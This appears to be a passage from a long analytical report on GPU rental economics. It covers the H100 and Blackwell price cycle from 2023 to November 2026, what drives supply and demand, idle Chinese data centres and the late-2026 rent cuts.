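The model also shows why rental prices are hard to interpret. Suppose the price rises by 15% and e is known to be 2. Efficiency might have doubled while the number of GPUs grew by half, as in the table. Demand might have grown by a third with nothing else changing. Or a quarter of the GPUs might have gone off the market. All three give the same price but mean very different things for AI. Economists call this an identification problem. B, A and N can't be worked out from the price alone, and in practice nobody knows e either.

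Knowing the quantity as well as the price helps a good deal:

| Rental price | GPU-hours rented | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Up | Up | Demand for GPUs grew faster than supply |
| Down | Down | Demand for GPUs shrank |
| Down | Up | Supply grew faster than demand |
| Up | Down | Supply shrank |

Supply and demand usually move together, so the table is only a guide to which changed more. It also can't separate the effects of better models from those of better software, because both affect prices through demand for GPUs. More efficient software puts the market in the first row if e is above 1 and in the second if e is below 1. Separating the two effects requires a third number, the tokens produced per GPU-hour, which AI companies rarely publish.

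Captive compute can make a rise in demand look like a fall in supply. If a lab signs a five-year contract for 10,000 GPUs that had been on the open market, outsiders see fewer GPUs rented at a higher price, just as they would if supply had shrunk.

The best way to separate the causes of a price rise is to find an event that affects only one part of the market. *The Usefulness Gap in Proof-of-Useful-Work* (2026) found one on the marketplace Vast.ai, where people began using cheap GPUs to mine a cryptocurrency called Pearl. Utilisation of the cheap cards jumped from 57% to 94%, and their median price rose by 38%. Data-centre GPUs such as the H100 cost too much for most miners, and their prices rose by 15% over the same period. Subtracting the 15% rise from the 38% rise gives an estimate of 23 percentage points due to mining, with the rest due to general demand for AI.

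This comparison works only if the prices of both kinds of GPU would have risen equally without the miners. Six months of stable prices beforehand make that more believable. The comparison may still understate the miners' effect, since some people who lost their cheap cards to miners probably rented better ones and pushed up those prices too. Investors care about how a better AI model affects prices, but an unaffected group is much harder to find for that question because a better model changes the demand for nearly every GPU.

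### Why an old chip might become more valuable

In *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, a March 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, SemiAnalysis's founder Dylan Patel (no relation) argued that an H100 was worth more than it had been three years earlier. He first laid out the opposing argument, that Nvidia roughly triples performance with each generation while raising the price by 50% to 100%. By that reasoning, an H100 that rented for $2.00 an hour in 2024 should be worth about $1.00 once Blackwells are plentiful and $0.70 once Rubins are.

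Patel agrees that this would happen if factories could make unlimited numbers of the newest chip. Because they can't, he thinks renters pay according to what a chip can earn. GPT-5.4 is a far better model than GPT-4 and takes less computing to run, so the same H100 can produce more tokens than before, and each token is worth more. In the model's terms, A and B have both risen while N has not kept up.

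The two views are more compatible than they seem. If an old chip and a new one can do the same job, renters will compare the cost per token, so a chip with a third of the output should rent for a third of the price. But this sets only the ratio between the two prices. Scarcity determines whether the chips rent for $3.00 and $1.00 or for $9.00 and $3.00. Competition from Blackwell can therefore lower the H100's price relative to a Blackwell's while scarcity keeps both prices high in dollars.

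Actual price ratios between GPUs don't match their performance ratios, though. On one large model, Nishball and colleagues found that a rack of GB300s produced about 17 times as many tokens per GPU as H100s did. Sarı's median price for a B300, a close relative of the GB300, is only 2.4 times the H100's. Nobody with a choice would run that model on an H100. The people renting H100s must either have smaller jobs, for which the gap is narrower, or be unable to get a Blackwell GPU. If most of them can't get one, much of the H100's value comes from the shortage of better GPUs and would disappear when the shortage ended.

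Patel's evidence is that AI labs had signed two- and three-year deals for H100s at up to $2.40 an hour, for chips that cost a large operator about $1.40 an hour to provide over five years. Labs wouldn't commit that much money for that long on a whim. But a price alone doesn't show its cause. The $2.40 could come from better models, a shortage of new chips, or both, and Patel's own argument relies on both. He also has a commercial interest, since SemiAnalysis helps customers find GPUs.

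### A chip that does a skilled worker's job

Dwarkesh Patel extended this argument to human-level AI. By some estimates, an H100 and a human brain each perform around a million billion operations per second. Patel suggested that if an H100 could run an AI as capable as a person, it could do close to the work of someone who produces a six-figure sum each year, and would pay for itself in a couple of months.

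He called the numbers hand-wavy, and the brain estimate is the weakest of them. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, while the brain may hold the equivalent of petabytes, or millions of gigabytes. Still, the sums are worth doing. A $100,000 salary comes to $11.42 an hour over all 8,760 hours in a year, or $50 an hour over 2,000 working hours. So a chip that took all year to do one person's yearly work could rent for up to about $11 an hour, and one that worked at a person's pace day and night could rent for up to $50. An H100 rents for about $3.

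Part of that gap between what chips cost to rent and what they earn has already opened. In a later interview, *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*, Patel says that compute typically rents for $10 million to $15 million per megawatt per year, while Anthropic's revenue has reached $50 million per megawatt. At about 480 Blackwells per megawatt, that is $2.40 to $3.60 per GPU-hour in rent and about $12 in revenue. Dwarkesh Patel found this odd and asked why the rent didn't rise to match the revenue.

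One answer, illustrated by the made-up market with the bank, is that Anthropic isn't the last customer served. Dylan Patel points out that anyone can rent a rack of Blackwells, download a free Chinese model such as Kimi, and sell its tokens for more than the rack costs. Those sellers are closer to being the last customer, so their earnings influence the price more. The $12 is also an average, and Anthropic's next thousand GPUs might earn less than its first thousand.

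Finance also helps set the price. Most cloud companies need a signed customer before they can borrow, which gives them little bargaining power. SpaceX built first and looked for customers afterwards, and according to Patel it sold computing to Anthropic and Google for $25 million to $40 million per megawatt, or about $6.00 to $9.50 per GPU-hour. So rents can rise towards what the best customers earn. Patel still expects most computing to sell for less than $20 million per megawatt, or about $4.75 per GPU-hour, even at the end of 2027.

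**Competition among chips** is the most serious objection to the idea that rent would settle near the wage. If a chip that costs $1.40 an hour to provide could rent for $11 or $50, everyone who could would build more until the rent fell. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024) derives formally that, after a period of adjustment, the machines that do newly automated work earn only the ordinary market return on capital.

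The rent and the wage could still end up equal if the wage fell. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) summarises a model by the economist Pascual Restrepo in which wages converge on the cost of the computing needed to replace the worker. Dylan Patel similarly argued that a million extra software engineers, human or not, would lower what engineers earn. Dwarkesh Patel guesses that a gigawatt of chips could support about a million AI office workers. Dylan Patel expects about 50 gigawatts of new computing in 2027, so on that guess a single year's construction would add the equivalent of 50 million workers, and office salaries would be unlikely to stay at $100,000.

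Patel expects that by 2028 or 2029 the tightest limit on chip supply will be the machines that print the finest features onto chips. Only the Dutch company ASML makes them, and it produces about 70 a year, which may rise to a little over 100 by 2030. Scarcity could therefore keep rents above cost for several years. During that time, the owner of a chip that can do a worker's job might earn far more than the chip costs, but afterwards probably wouldn't.

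**Falling token prices** pass much of the gain to users. OpenAI cut Luna's price to $0.20 per million tokens read and $1.20 per million written, partly because cheap Chinese models were competing for the same customers. Some prices rise, as Willison noted when Google scheduled two Gemini 4 models to double in price on 1 December 2026. But over several years, the price of a given level of intelligence has dropped roughly a thousandfold, according to Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis in the 2026 version of their paper. A chip's revenue is the price of a token multiplied by the number of tokens it produces, so after that drop a GPU would have to do an old task about a thousand times as efficiently to support the same rent. Patel's argument therefore depends on labs continually finding new and more valuable work for old chips, because competition would otherwise gradually erase the gain.

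The labs also keep a share of the revenue from their models. Nishball and colleagues estimate that Anthropic's gross margin on running its models rose from 38% to over 70% in the first months of 2026, which means the share of revenue it spent on computing fell from 62% to under 30%. If nothing else had changed, the owners of the chips would have received about half as much for the same tokens.

Suppliers of **other bottlenecks**, such as power and memory, can take the money instead. Patel reckons that doubling the cost of power adds only about ten cents to the H100's $1.40 an hour. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* puts the loss from waiting for power much higher, at $2.40 for every hour a GPU sits without it. At that rate, a site with 48,000 GPUs loses about $1 billion for each year of delay. When grid connections are scarce, the owner of a connected site can demand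 most of what the chips would earn, because they earn nothing without power.

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) simulates an economy with AI "digital workers" and includes limits of this kind, such as energy. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) raises the possibility that human-level AI would make both computers and labour cheaper relative to energy, housing and food. In that case, income would shift from workers to energy producers as chips took over the work.

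Nishball and colleagues found that memory prices rose sixfold in the year to May 2026, and Patel estimates that memory accounts for about 30% of the largest technology companies' capital spending in 2026. Higher memory prices make new servers more expensive, so the owner of an old H100 can charge more to rent it out, even if AI models haven't improved.

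## The rise and fall of rental prices from 2023 to October 2026

The price of renting an H100 fell for more than two years and hit bottom in October 2025. It then took five months to win back what it had lost over the previous year and a half. SemiAnalysis covers the whole period with its survey of one-year contracts and its hourly composite, which leans towards hyperscalers' prices:

| Period | One-year H100 contract (middle half of prices) | H100 hourly composite |
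|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2023 | $2.65–3.30 | $6.62 |
| Spring 2024 | $2.20–2.50 | $4.77 |
| Late 2024 | $1.90–2.10 | $3.91 |
| Spring 2025 | $1.80–2.10 | $3.34 |
| July 2025 | $1.70–2.00 | $2.79 |
| October 2025 | $1.45–1.95 | $2.84 |
| January 2026 | $1.50–2.05 | $2.82 |
| March 2026 | $2.00–2.70 | $2.80 |
| April 2026 | $2.10–2.70 | none |

The midpoint of the H100 contract range was $2.35 in March 2026, so the surge of early 2026 only returned it to its level in spring 2024, when prices were falling.

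### The scramble of 2023

ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and within months hundreds of companies wanted to train their own language models. By August 2023, Microsoft's and Google's clouds had effectively run out of H100s for customers who wanted hundreds or thousands, and Amazon's was close to running out, according to *Nvidia H100 GPUs* (2023), a widely read post that drew on conversations with cloud executives and researchers.

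The post estimated demand for H100s at 50,000 for OpenAI, up to 100,000 for Meta, 30,000 for each of the four biggest clouds and 100,000 for the smaller clouds combined. Adding a few other AI labs brought the total to about 432,000 chips, worth roughly $15 billion. By comparison, Nvidia's entire data-centre business had revenue of $4.28 billion between February and April. The total was too high because, as the post noted, it counted some chips twice, once for the cloud that wanted to buy them and again for the lab that wanted to rent them from that cloud.

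Supply couldn't grow quickly. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes the H100, was limited by its capacity for packaging, the step that joins the processor to its memory, and each chip took about six months to make. Nvidia raised its prices somewhat, but not enough to bring demand down to what it could supply. Instead, it mostly chose which customers to supply, and the others had to rent.

H100 rents started at about $4.70 an hour and rose above $8, according to Eugene Cheah's October 2024 essay *$2 H100s*. At $4.70, an H100 that cost $50,000 to buy and install paid for itself in under 18 months. Cloud companies had the bargaining power to demand commitments of three to five years at more than $4 an hour, often with at least half paid upfront.

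These figures are well above SemiAnalysis's range for one-year contracts, which topped out at $3.30 in the second half of the year. Cheah was describing start-ups rushing to train a model before their next fundraising round, while SemiAnalysis was describing the middle of the market. The composite's $6.62 probably reflects hyperscalers' hourly prices. Nvidia was already shipping far more chips than it had a year earlier, so all three measures were high because of demand.

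One cloud executive quoted in *Nvidia H100 GPUs* thought some start-ups that had raised huge sums might fail and put their older A100s back on the market, and the start-ups' H100s also returned to the market.

### Buyers become sellers in 2024

By the start of 2024, an H100 rented for about $2.85 an hour. That August, customers who bid at auction for rentals of a few days or weeks paid $1 to $2 an hour.

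Cheah, whose company Featherless.AI sells access to open-weight models, gave several reasons for the fall in prices. H100s that customers ordered in 2023 had arrived at least six months late and were finally running. The biggest model builders, such as Meta and xAI, were moving from rented clusters to their own data centres. Graphics cards left over from cryptocurrency mining were good enough to run small models.

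Some of the supply came from customers subletting GPUs they had rented. Suppose a start-up has signed for 64 H100s at $4.00 an hour for three years and finishes training its model halfway through the contract. It still owes $3.4 million. If it sublets the GPUs at $2.00, it recovers half of that, and even at $1.00 it recovers $840,000. A cloud company that has to repay the loan on its servers can't go that low for long. A few tenants in this position can therefore set the price at the cheap end of the market. By October 2024, Cheah's editor counted seven resale marketplaces with H100s under $2.

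Many start-ups were in this position because open-weight models, which anyone can download, had improved. Meta's Llama 3 and others were good enough that most companies no longer needed to train their own model, which takes at least 16 servers. They could fine-tune a free one on four or fewer. Cheah estimated that fewer than 50 teams in the world still needed 16 or more H100 servers for training at any one time, and that there were more than 50 clusters of that size.

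His counts are rough, and as a renter of GPUs he had reason to welcome low prices. The auction prices also exaggerated the slump. SemiAnalysis's one-year midpoint was still $2.30 that summer and didn't reach $2.00 until the last quarter of the year. But his account explains a cause of the slump that a price chart can't show. On the open market the slump looked like a jump in supply, and the delayed chips were new supply. The resold chips, however, already existed and came onto the market because their tenants no longer wanted them, so that part of the slump was a fall in demand caused by better AI models.

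### Amazon's cut and the low of October 2025

Contract prices fell gradually through 2025. The midpoint fell only from $2.00 to $1.95 in the first quarter, when the Chinese lab DeepSeek released its cheap R1 model.

In June 2025, Amazon cut its H100 prices. SemiAnalysis's composite fell 16%, from an average of $3.34 in the spring to $2.79 in July, while the one-year midpoint fell 5%. Amazon's cut probably explains most of the difference. Neoclouds had been lowering their prices for two years by then, so Amazon was catching up. Someone who watched only the composite would have dated the weakness in demand to the summer of 2025 and missed the shortage that followed.

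The one-year price bottomed out in October 2025 at a midpoint of $1.70. Cheah had calculated that a new H100 would lose money over five years at $1.65, even if customers rented it all the time.

Owners' expectations helped push the price that low. SemiAnalysis recalls that cloud companies still had plenty of free GPUs in 2025 and competed hard to fill them before the next generation arrived. An owner who expects rents to be lower next year will accept a discount today to sign a customer. When most owners expect this, rents fall even if demand hasn't changed.

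### Why experts expected Hopper prices to keep falling

Many commentators expected older GPUs to lose value quickly. The venture capital firm Sequoia Capital had argued earlier that buyers were overestimating how well H100s would hold their value, because each new Nvidia generation would be so much better than the last. In the month when rental prices were lowest, DSHR's Blog (2025) argued that the big technology companies were writing off "rapidly depreciating" chips too slowly. Michael Burry, the investor known for betting against American mortgages before 2008, doubted that customers would keep paying for old GPUs once new ones were available, although a16z's *Charts of the Week* noted at the time that people were still renting the even older A100.

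*AI Chip Lifespans*, published in December 2025 by Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, argued that if old chips really were in demand, rental prices would show it. It also explained that an old chip such as the H100 could suddenly become worthless, because nobody will run it once its electricity and cooling cost more than its tokens can earn.

The H100 was far from that point. Even the October low was about nine times the cost of electricity, estimated earlier at 19 cents per GPU-hour. The one-year rental price then rose 38% between October and March, which was a clear result on Princeton CITP's test.

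The forecast was wrong partly because Blackwell was a weaker rival to the H100 in 2025 than its specifications suggested. After benchmarking more than 2,000 H100s, Patel and Nishball (2025) of SemiAnalysis concluded that the comparison was less simple than Nvidia made out. According to a summary of their work on Podcast Pipeline (2025), a rack of Blackwell GB200s had to train 1.6 times as fast as H100s to match them on cost, and hardware faults and immature software had kept everyone from using the racks for the largest training runs. New software had also raised the H100's speed in one standard training test by 57% during 2024.

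The Blackwell chips that did reach the open market lowered their own rental price. The gap between B200 and H200 prices shrank that autumn because of a wave of new Blackwell supply, according to Tunguz (2026), so the B200's price fell toward the H200's. With the prices nearly equal, most renters should have preferred the B200, which should then have lowered the H200's price.

Forecasters had expected H100 rental prices to fall because they assumed that renters would be able to switch to Blackwell. Prices didn't fall as expected because the spare Blackwells ran out. Blackwell arrived in huge numbers, but most of it went to companies that were never going to offer it to those customers. Narahari (2026) reported in *Blackwell & Vera Rubin GPU Price Increase 2027*, on Akash Network's blog, that Microsoft, Google, Meta and Amazon had ordered so many in advance that most of Nvidia's output was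 already committed into 2027.

### From $1.70 to a shortage

By late January 2026 the one-year H100 price had passed $2.00, according to SemiAnalysis, and it rose another 15% to 20% in the next few weeks. When the firm looked for 64 Hopper GPUs, half the providers it asked had none. Every cluster due to open before August or September already had a customer.

Amazon raised its prices seven months after cutting them. A server with eight H200s went from $34.61 to $39.80 an hour, or from $4.33 to $4.98 per GPU, according to *Why Blackwell Didn’t Ease the H100 Market* (2026), published by a company that makes loans secured by GPUs.

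Blackwell prices rose further and faster. *The Beginning of Scarcity in AI* (Tunguz, 2026), published in mid-April, cites *Wall Street Journal* figures of $4.08 an hour for a Blackwell GPU, up from $2.75 two months earlier. CoreWeave had raised its prices by 20% and its minimum contract from one year to three. On Ornn's index, the B200 rose 114%, from $2.31 in early March to $4.95 in late April. If the two sets of figures are comparable, the B200's price fell between mid-February and early March, so the 114% is measured from a low point, and the rise from mid-February to late April was 80%.

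The rise wasn't steady. During the late-May swing in Ornn's H100 index, contracts based on it peaked at $2.94 and then lost between 3% and 9%, according to LeoDex's *H100 GPU rental rates retreat after May spike, Bloomberg Terminal index shows* (2026). Renewal prices better reflected what ordinary customers faced. In June, the head of Baseten, a company that runs AI models for other businesses, disclosed that its cloud suppliers wanted 94% more for its B200s from October, as Wallstreetcn's *NVIDIA B200 Lease Rates Set to Double* (2026) reported. The price would rise from $2.63 to $5.10, according to CFi.CN's *B200租金暴涨94% AI算力荒延续* (2026). Buying 1,000 GPUs instead would have meant waiting 12 to 15 months.

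After a weak July, posted prices rose in the autumn. On 1 October, Nebius raised its on-demand rates by 17% for the H100 (to $4.50), 20% for the H200 (to $5.40), 19% for the B200 (to $8.50) and 21% for the B300 (to $9.50), according to TMTPost's *GPU租赁最高涨21%，云计算服务提供商Nebius盘前涨超9%*.

According to late-October figures, the H200 rented for roughly 160% more than in January, the B200 for about 120% more and the H100 for about 35% more. Other series support the figures for the H100 and the B200. SemiAnalysis's midpoint price for one-year H100 rentals rose 35% between January and April, and Ornn's B200 price had already doubled by the spring.

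The 160% rise for the H200 is harder to believe. The H200 is an H100 with more and faster memory, and it costs 20% more on Nebius's price list and 18% more in Sarı's November medians. If the H200 had risen by 160% while the H100 rose by 35%, an 18% gap in November would mean that the H200 was about 40% cheaper than the H100 in January, which is implausible for the better chip. The 160% more likely comes from a small number of H200 deals, or from an index whose mix of sellers changed during the year.

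### What caused the rise in 2026

The total supply of GPUs was growing very fast. Nvidia's data-centre revenue was $89.0 billion in the three months to 26 July 2026, up 117% on the year before, according to IntuitionLabs. Part of that increase came from higher prices, but even if the average price of Nvidia's hardware had risen by half, it would still have shipped about 45% more of it. Some of those chips were probably still waiting for a building and a power connection. Even so, prices and quantities rose together, as happens when demand grows faster than supply. The proposed explanations differ mainly on where the demand came from and how much supply failed to reach the open market.

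Coding agents and open-weight models are the sources of demand with the best supporting figures. A coding agent rereads its files and its own earlier output at every step, so it uses far more tokens than a chat does. SemiAnalysis reported that Anthropic, which makes Claude Code, one of the most popular coding agents, increased its annualised revenue from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $25 billion about a quarter later.

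Anthropic's GPU use grew less than its revenue. If its spending on running its models fell from 62% of revenue to 30% over the same months, as the margin estimates above imply, the annual bill rose from about $5.6 billion to $7.5 billion. The extra $1.9 billion would rent about 92,000 H100s for a year at $2.35 an hour. That excludes the chips Anthropic uses to train new models, and the dates of the two estimates may not match exactly. But in a market where it was hard to find 64 GPUs, 92,000 is a lot for one company to add in a quarter.

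The evidence for open-weight models is traffic on the marketplace OpenRouter, which doubled from 6.4 trillion tokens a week to 13 trillion between January and February, according to *Why Blackwell Didn't Ease the H100 Market*. The venture firm a16z found a similar doubling, probably in the same data. In its account, reposted by Coinlive, the average price of paid tokens fell from about 90 cents per million to 50 cents over the same period, so spending rose by only about 11%. At 50 cents per million, 13 trillion tokens bring in $6.5 million a week, enough to rent about 16,000 H100s. OpenRouter's traffic is a useful sign that people were using open-weight models much more, but it is too small to have caused a shortage.

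**Video and image generation** tools such as ByteDance's Seedance and Google's Nano Banana were a major source of demand early in the year, according to SemiAnalysis. SemiAnalysis may be right, because each clip takes a lot of computing and users make many attempts, but it gives no count of tokens or GPUs.

**More expensive memory** is the main supply-side explanation. In early 2026, ordinary server memory chips cost four to five times as much as a year earlier. Server makers then raised their prices by more than their own costs had risen. Some cloud companies postponed or cancelled clusters because they no longer expected good enough returns, though SemiAnalysis doesn't estimate how many.

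Memory costs also continued to climb. Narahari reports that Nvidia told large customers to expect to pay 15% to 17% more for servers delivered from early 2027, and that hardware makes up perhaps 50% to 70% of the cost of a GPU-hour. A 17% rise in hardware prices would add 8% to 12% to rents. If server prices had risen by about that much in early 2026, memory would explain roughly a quarter of the H100's 38% rise. The true share could be larger, because higher memory costs also reduce the supply of GPUs when they cause clusters to be cancelled.

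The October price list from Nebius fits this explanation quite well. The company also raised its rates for servers without GPUs, by 25% for processors and 41% for memory. Demand for AI chips can't directly explain an increase on machines that have none, though AI agents do run plenty of ordinary software. Rising costs across the whole data centre are a simpler explanation for that part. They can't be the whole story of the year, however, since the oldest GPUs got cheaper. In Sarı's index the median for chips from before 2020 fell from $1.77 to $1.06 between October 2024 and November 2026. Whatever raised rents applied mostly to chips that can run current models. (Tighter lending to cloud companies is another possible cause.)

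**AI labs renewing old contracts** kept many Hopper GPUs off the market, although people who expected H100s to become plentiful were counting on labs to return them when three-year contracts signed in 2023 ended in 2026. SemiAnalysis found some labs renewing at exactly the rate they had agreed two or three years before, and others signing for several more years. This evidence comes from what providers told the firm when it was looking for GPUs, so it shows that renewals were common but not how many chips they covered. Like other captive compute, renewed clusters reflect demand, but other renters see only a shortage of supply.

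**Hoarding** is the hardest of these causes to measure. Customers who had on-demand GPUs kept them even after prices rose because they feared they wouldn't get them back. Cloud companies did much the same by ordering hardware before its price rose further, which made it scarcer. SemiAnalysis thinks this made the price rise self-reinforcing. A GPU that is rented but barely used still counts as demand in every index and utilisation figure, so nobody outside the company renting it can tell how much of the shortage was due to hoarding.

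SemiAnalysis expected rents to go much higher. It argued that AI tools return five to ten times what they cost, so customers could pay much more before cutting back. That may be true of the firm's own analysts, who were using billions of tokens a week, but the market price depends on the customers who get the least out of a GPU. A company that rents extra machines just in case gets very little out of them and can give them up at short notice. Some sellers cut their prices in November 2026, possibly because hoarders had begun to give up their GPUs, though it could equally be because many new GPUs had arrived at once.

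## Idle data centres in China and the price cuts of November 2026

Between 2023 and 2025, Chinese companies and local governments built hundreds of AI data centres, and most of the capacity went unused. Yet H100 rents in China fell no further than elsewhere. In November 2026, after a year of shortage, SpaceX and other sellers cut their rents, and American investors began to worry about overbuilding too.

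### Who built the Chinese data centres

In March 2025 the journalist Caiwei Chen reported in MIT Technology Review that many of the new centres stood empty, months after the height of the building boom. According to AIwire's *China's Race to Build AI Datacenters Has Hit a Wall* (2025), a summary of Chen's investigation, Chinese news outlets reported that up to 80% of the new capacity was unused.

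The boom began after OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, when Chinese companies rushed to stockpile AI chips. By early 2024 they and local governments had announced more than 500 data-centre projects, according to Sixth Tone's *Can China's Unused Data Centers Get a Second Life?* A 2021 state plan called "Eastern Data, Western Computing" was already steering data centres towards the poorer western provinces, at an estimated cost of up to 400 billion yuan ($56 billion).

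Local governments and their investment companies make up about 35% of the investors. Their performance targets covered money invested, racks installed and theoretical computing power, according to *全国500座智算中心* (赛格大道, 2026), an essay on the Chinese business site Huxiu. A centre could meet all these targets on its opening day without any customers. One county in Shandong planned a centre costing 1.5 billion yuan.

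The private companies that went into GPU rental included makers of toys, dyes and television programmes, according to *囤卡三年*, another Huxiu essay (偏科声, 2026). The best known was Hongbo, a lottery-ticket printer whose shares rose almost 600% in 2023 after it set up an AI centre with Nvidia. In the first half of 2026 its computing revenue fell 91%, and the subsidiary that ran the business had more liabilities than assets. A company like Hongbo could raise its share price by announcing a data centre, long before the centre had any tenants.

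### Why so much of it stood idle

China had idle data centres before DeepSeek released R1, the model Sixth Tone mostly blames for them. R1 matched a leading OpenAI model with a fraction of the computing power in January 2025. Light Reading's *China's Hectic AI Rollout Has Left Data Centers Idling* (2024) had described the excess capacity four months earlier. Operators had overestimated demand, and many lacked the skills to run complicated AI jobs. DeepSeek probably added to the excess by persuading more companies to stop training their own models. Of the 144 companies that registered language models with the Chinese authorities in 2024, only about 10% were still investing seriously in large-scale training a year later.

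Location was a second problem. Western China has 32.6% of the country's AI computing capacity but only about 11% of the demand, while the east has 55.9% of the capacity and 74% of the demand, according to *让500座智算中心“好用又赚钱”* (郭, 2026). Data can take 100 milliseconds to travel between some regions and Shanghai, against a target of 5 milliseconds. That is too slow for jobs such as guiding driverless cars, but it hardly matters to a chatbot user who already waits several seconds for an answer. Distance therefore can't explain all the idleness, and some remote places are thriving. Ulanqab in Inner Mongolia, which has cheap electricity and is fairly close to Beijing, had 12.5 gigawatts of data centres running or planned by June 2026.

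The choice of chip mattered at least as much. Centres with Nvidia or Huawei Ascend chips are full, and customers have already booked their new capacity, while most centres with lesser-known Chinese chips are idle. Most AI software runs on Nvidia's tools, and moving it to an obscure chip is expensive and might not work. Poor engineering can also waste good chips. 观察者网's *中国算力过剩是个伪命题，但比它更危险的事正在发生* (2026) points out that 1,000 GPUs with slow connections between them may do less work than 200 in a well-tuned cluster.

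### Shortage and idleness together

China's large technology companies were badly short of GPUs throughout this period. In 2026 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said that almost none of the cards in its servers were idle. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said that his company was short of computing power whether it rented or built, and it planned to drop some loss-making businesses to free up money for chips. Chinese AI services handled about 100 billion tokens a day in early 2024 and more than 140 trillion a day in March 2026. In June 2026 the state magazine 半月谈 ran an article headlined *算力供给：短缺与闲置并存* ("Computing supply: shortage and idleness coexist").

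China had more than 500 AI computing centres in use and almost 400 more planned or under construction. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, counted 3.8 billion GPU-hours of capacity in 2025, of which customers used 1.4 billion, or 36.8%.

Such figures need some care because "utilisation" has several meanings. It can refer to the share of racks with servers in them, the share of servers switched on, how hard each chip is working, how much of that work is useful, or how much of the capacity has paying customers. Zhang Jin of Tencent Cloud estimated average GPU utilisation at 30% by multiplying two factors, as 科技四少 (2026) reports in *警惕算力泡沫*. The chips ran at about 60% of their potential speed, and they were about 50% loaded:

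0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3

A fully rented data centre could score 30% on this measure if its tenants used their GPUs badly, so the figure doesn't mean that 70% of the chips were unrented. The 80% estimate is even looser when applied to AI, because the version quoted by the bank JPMorgan covers all data centres, including those with no AI chips. Some space was physically empty, though. At one park in western China, operators had filled less than 20% of a new hall meant for 100,000 Chinese-made chips.

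### What happened to Chinese rents

In early 2024, a server with eight H100s rented for 120,000 to 180,000 yuan a month in China. Ten months later it rented for about 75,000, a fall from between $2.90 and $4.30 per GPU-hour to about $1.80. (KrASIA's *Nvidia GPU rentals drop sharply, but experts say no cause for panic* gives the monthly prices as per card, but 偏科声 quotes a similar sum for a whole eight-GPU server, which is far more plausible.) Outside China, H100s rented for about $2.85 an hour in early 2024 and for $1 to $2 in the August auctions.

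In the year when reporters were finding empty data centres all over China, the price of an H100 there was close to the price in the rest of the world. Prices fell in both markets partly because renters everywhere were waiting for Blackwell and giving up on training their own models. Chinese hoarders who had bought H100s through Hong Kong and Singapore added to the surplus, but the price doesn't show how much they added.

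Rents for weaker hardware fell much further. One operator's rent for low-end servers fell by more than 80%, from 30,000 yuan a month to less than 6,000. By October 2026, 偏科声 described the newest chips as almost impossible to get, while owners of the previous generation struggled to find tenants. An index of H100 prices would not have captured most of this, because the idle centres mostly held chips that no index tracks or had no chips at all.

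Overbuilding also lasted longer in China than it would have on rental income alone. Local governments subsidised construction and gave out vouchers for computing time, so a centre could stay open even when its customers' payments didn't cover its costs. The central government has since tightened approval for large new centres. It had aimed to have at least 60% of the country's data centres in use by the end of 2025.

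### How a rule about China freed chips for American customers

Chinese AI companies that couldn't get enough good chips at home rented them abroad. A third of the $49 billion invested in computing in the Malaysian state of Johor came from China, including more than $2.1 billion from ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department issued a rule that stops Chinese AI companies from using advanced American chips remotely through data centres in Southeast Asia.

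The owners of those chips suddenly needed new customers. *B300 rental prices fall as Asia's data centres look for US buyers* (Stan, 2026) reports that the head of Liquid Compute told Bloomberg that Asian data centres were "trying to broker it into the US". SemiAnalysis put the freed capacity at about 300 megawatts. If the sites hold Blackwells, at roughly 480 per megawatt, that is around 144,000 GPUs.

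The rule lowered prices by removing the Chinese companies from one part of the market, even though they needed as much computing as before, and probably more. Rents in the United States came under downward pressure while the shortage in China got worse.

### The cuts

On 24 November 2026 SemiAnalysis told clients that it saw signs of "a broader pricing cooldown". Its main example was SpaceX, which develops the Grok AI models and also rents out GPUs. SpaceX had cut its price for small Blackwell clusters from about $15–15.50 to $10–12 per GPU-hour, according to 自由時報's *SpaceX傳大砍輝達Blackwell GPU租金 最高降35％、Anthropic不再續租5萬顆H200* (2026). That brought the price for small customers close to what Anthropic and Google were paying for large blocks of GPUs.

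Anthropic had also decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 of SpaceX's H200s, and SpaceX began offering them to new tenants for early 2027 at around $5 an hour. SemiAnalysis reported this only to clients, and neither company had confirmed it when 自由時報 published the story on 27 November. Musk later confirmed the price cut but did not confirm why Anthropic was leaving.

The Information reported still larger falls a few days later. Rents on multi-year contracts for some of Nvidia's most advanced chips had dropped 30% to 40% in a few weeks, according to 财联社's *英伟达芯片租赁价据悉暴跌高达40%，“大空头”伯里：恐怕还要跌* (2026), a summary of its article. Cheah, the Featherless.AI founder who wrote *$2 H100s*, had signed new three- to five-year contracts for B200s and B300s at 20% below October's average. On 4 December SemiAnalysis published its own November figures, which showed a much smaller drop:

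| Price | Fall | Period |
|---|---|---|
| SpaceX, small Blackwell clusters | 20–35% | reported 24 November |
| The Information, some multi-year contracts | 30–40% | "a few weeks" |
| Cheah's B200 and B300 contracts | 20% | against October's average |
| Ornn, B300 | 24% | mid-October to 24 November |
| Ornn, H200 | 16% | November peak to 24 November |
| Ornn, B200 | 8.8% | 8 to 24 November |
| SemiAnalysis, B300 and GB300 contracts | 10% | October to November |

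These figures conflict less than they appear to. If a rent stays at $10.00 throughout October and then falls steadily to $8.00 by the end of November, the November average is $9.00. A survey of monthly averages would record a 10% fall, while a customer signing on the last day would pay 20% less than in October. The 30% to 40% figure is harder to reconcile with the others and probably describes the sellers who cut prices most.

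Many sellers were also cutting prices from a very high level. SpaceX's new price of $10 to $12 was still above the median posted price of a B300, $9.32 on Sarı's index, even though posted prices are usually on the high side. Its $5 price for an H200 was 23% below Ornn's price of $6.53 but 8% above Sarı's median of $4.61, so whether it was cheap depends on the index. The B200 still rented for 48% more than in late August (Parekh, 2026, *AI: SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine*).

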